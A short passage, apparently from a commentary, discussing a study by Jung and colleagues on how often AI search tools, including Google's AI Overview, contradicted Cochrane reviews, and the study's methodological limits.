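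Jung and colleagues don't report citation accuracy, so we can't tell how many of the faulty conclusions had good citations. The filter also removed any web page that mentioned Cochrane, which may have hidden some legitimate evidence. But missing evidence can't be the whole explanation, because Google's AI Overview, which they tested without the filter, still contradicted the review at least once in 56.3% of its conclusions.
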